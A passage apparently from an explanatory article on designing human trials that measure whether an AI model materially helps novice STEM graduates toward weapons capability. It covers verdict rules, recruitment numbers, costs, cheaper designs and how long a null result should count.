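If the verdict in either group were "for", the model would have reached the threshold as the developer reads it. If both verdicts were "against", the developer would have to accept the result as evidence that this model does not materially help individual STEM graduates under these conditions. If at least one verdict were inconclusive and neither were "for", the developer could keep its safeguards as a precaution but could not cite the trial as proof that AI helps novices. Testing two groups adds little risk of a false alarm, because if 10% succeeded with or without the model, chance would produce a gap of 15 points less than once in a thousand trials.

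The specification excludes both the film graduate and the chemist with a doctorate. It also covers only individuals, while Anthropic's threshold covers groups as well. After a null result, the developer could still argue that a programmer and a biologist working together would have succeeded, but that is a separate claim and would need a trial of pairs.

### The costs

Strict entry rules reduce the number of eligible participants. Amazon's researchers invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and 527 were usable as participants across four types of weapon. At that rate, finding 400 people would take more than 5,000 invitations. The number would probably be higher, because Amazon asked for one or two days of planning and this trial requires 16 weeks in a laboratory.

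The 400 participants would spend up to 128,000 hours in total, more than five times the maximum in the Boston trial. Righetti says most of that trial's costs were fixed, so the total cost would not rise fivefold, but pay and laboratory space would cost much more. Each additional type of novice would require another 200 participants.

A developer could save money by testing only the biology graduates. If almost all of them failed even with AI, graduates in other subjects would probably fail too. If they did much better with AI, the model would have reached the threshold, and the developer would not need to test engineers. This approach would not work if most biology graduates succeeded without AI, because the model might still help engineers a great deal. It also would not show how many more people the model makes capable.

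The results would become outdated quickly as new models came out. Righetti recommends a trial every six months, and developers would rely on faster tests of each model between trials. He also suggests that a trial could run continuously if necessary, with new participants joining as new models appear. Romero-Severson and colleagues would use a few large trials to find the moments when AI helps people or misleads them, then use those moments to build tests of later models that don't need human participants. Those tests would still be proxy evidence, but they would be based on problems that real novices had.

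Relying on occasional trials makes sense only if a developer can correct a mistake. Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs itself. A developer can't do that once it lets people download the model, so it would need the trial's result before release.

Null results become outdated faster than positive ones. If a model helps biology graduates, a more capable successor without safeguards probably will too, but if a model doesn't help them, the next one still may. The developer should therefore state in advance how long a null result will count, perhaps for six months or until a new model scores a set amount higher on a chosen test. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss any null result by saying that newer models are better.
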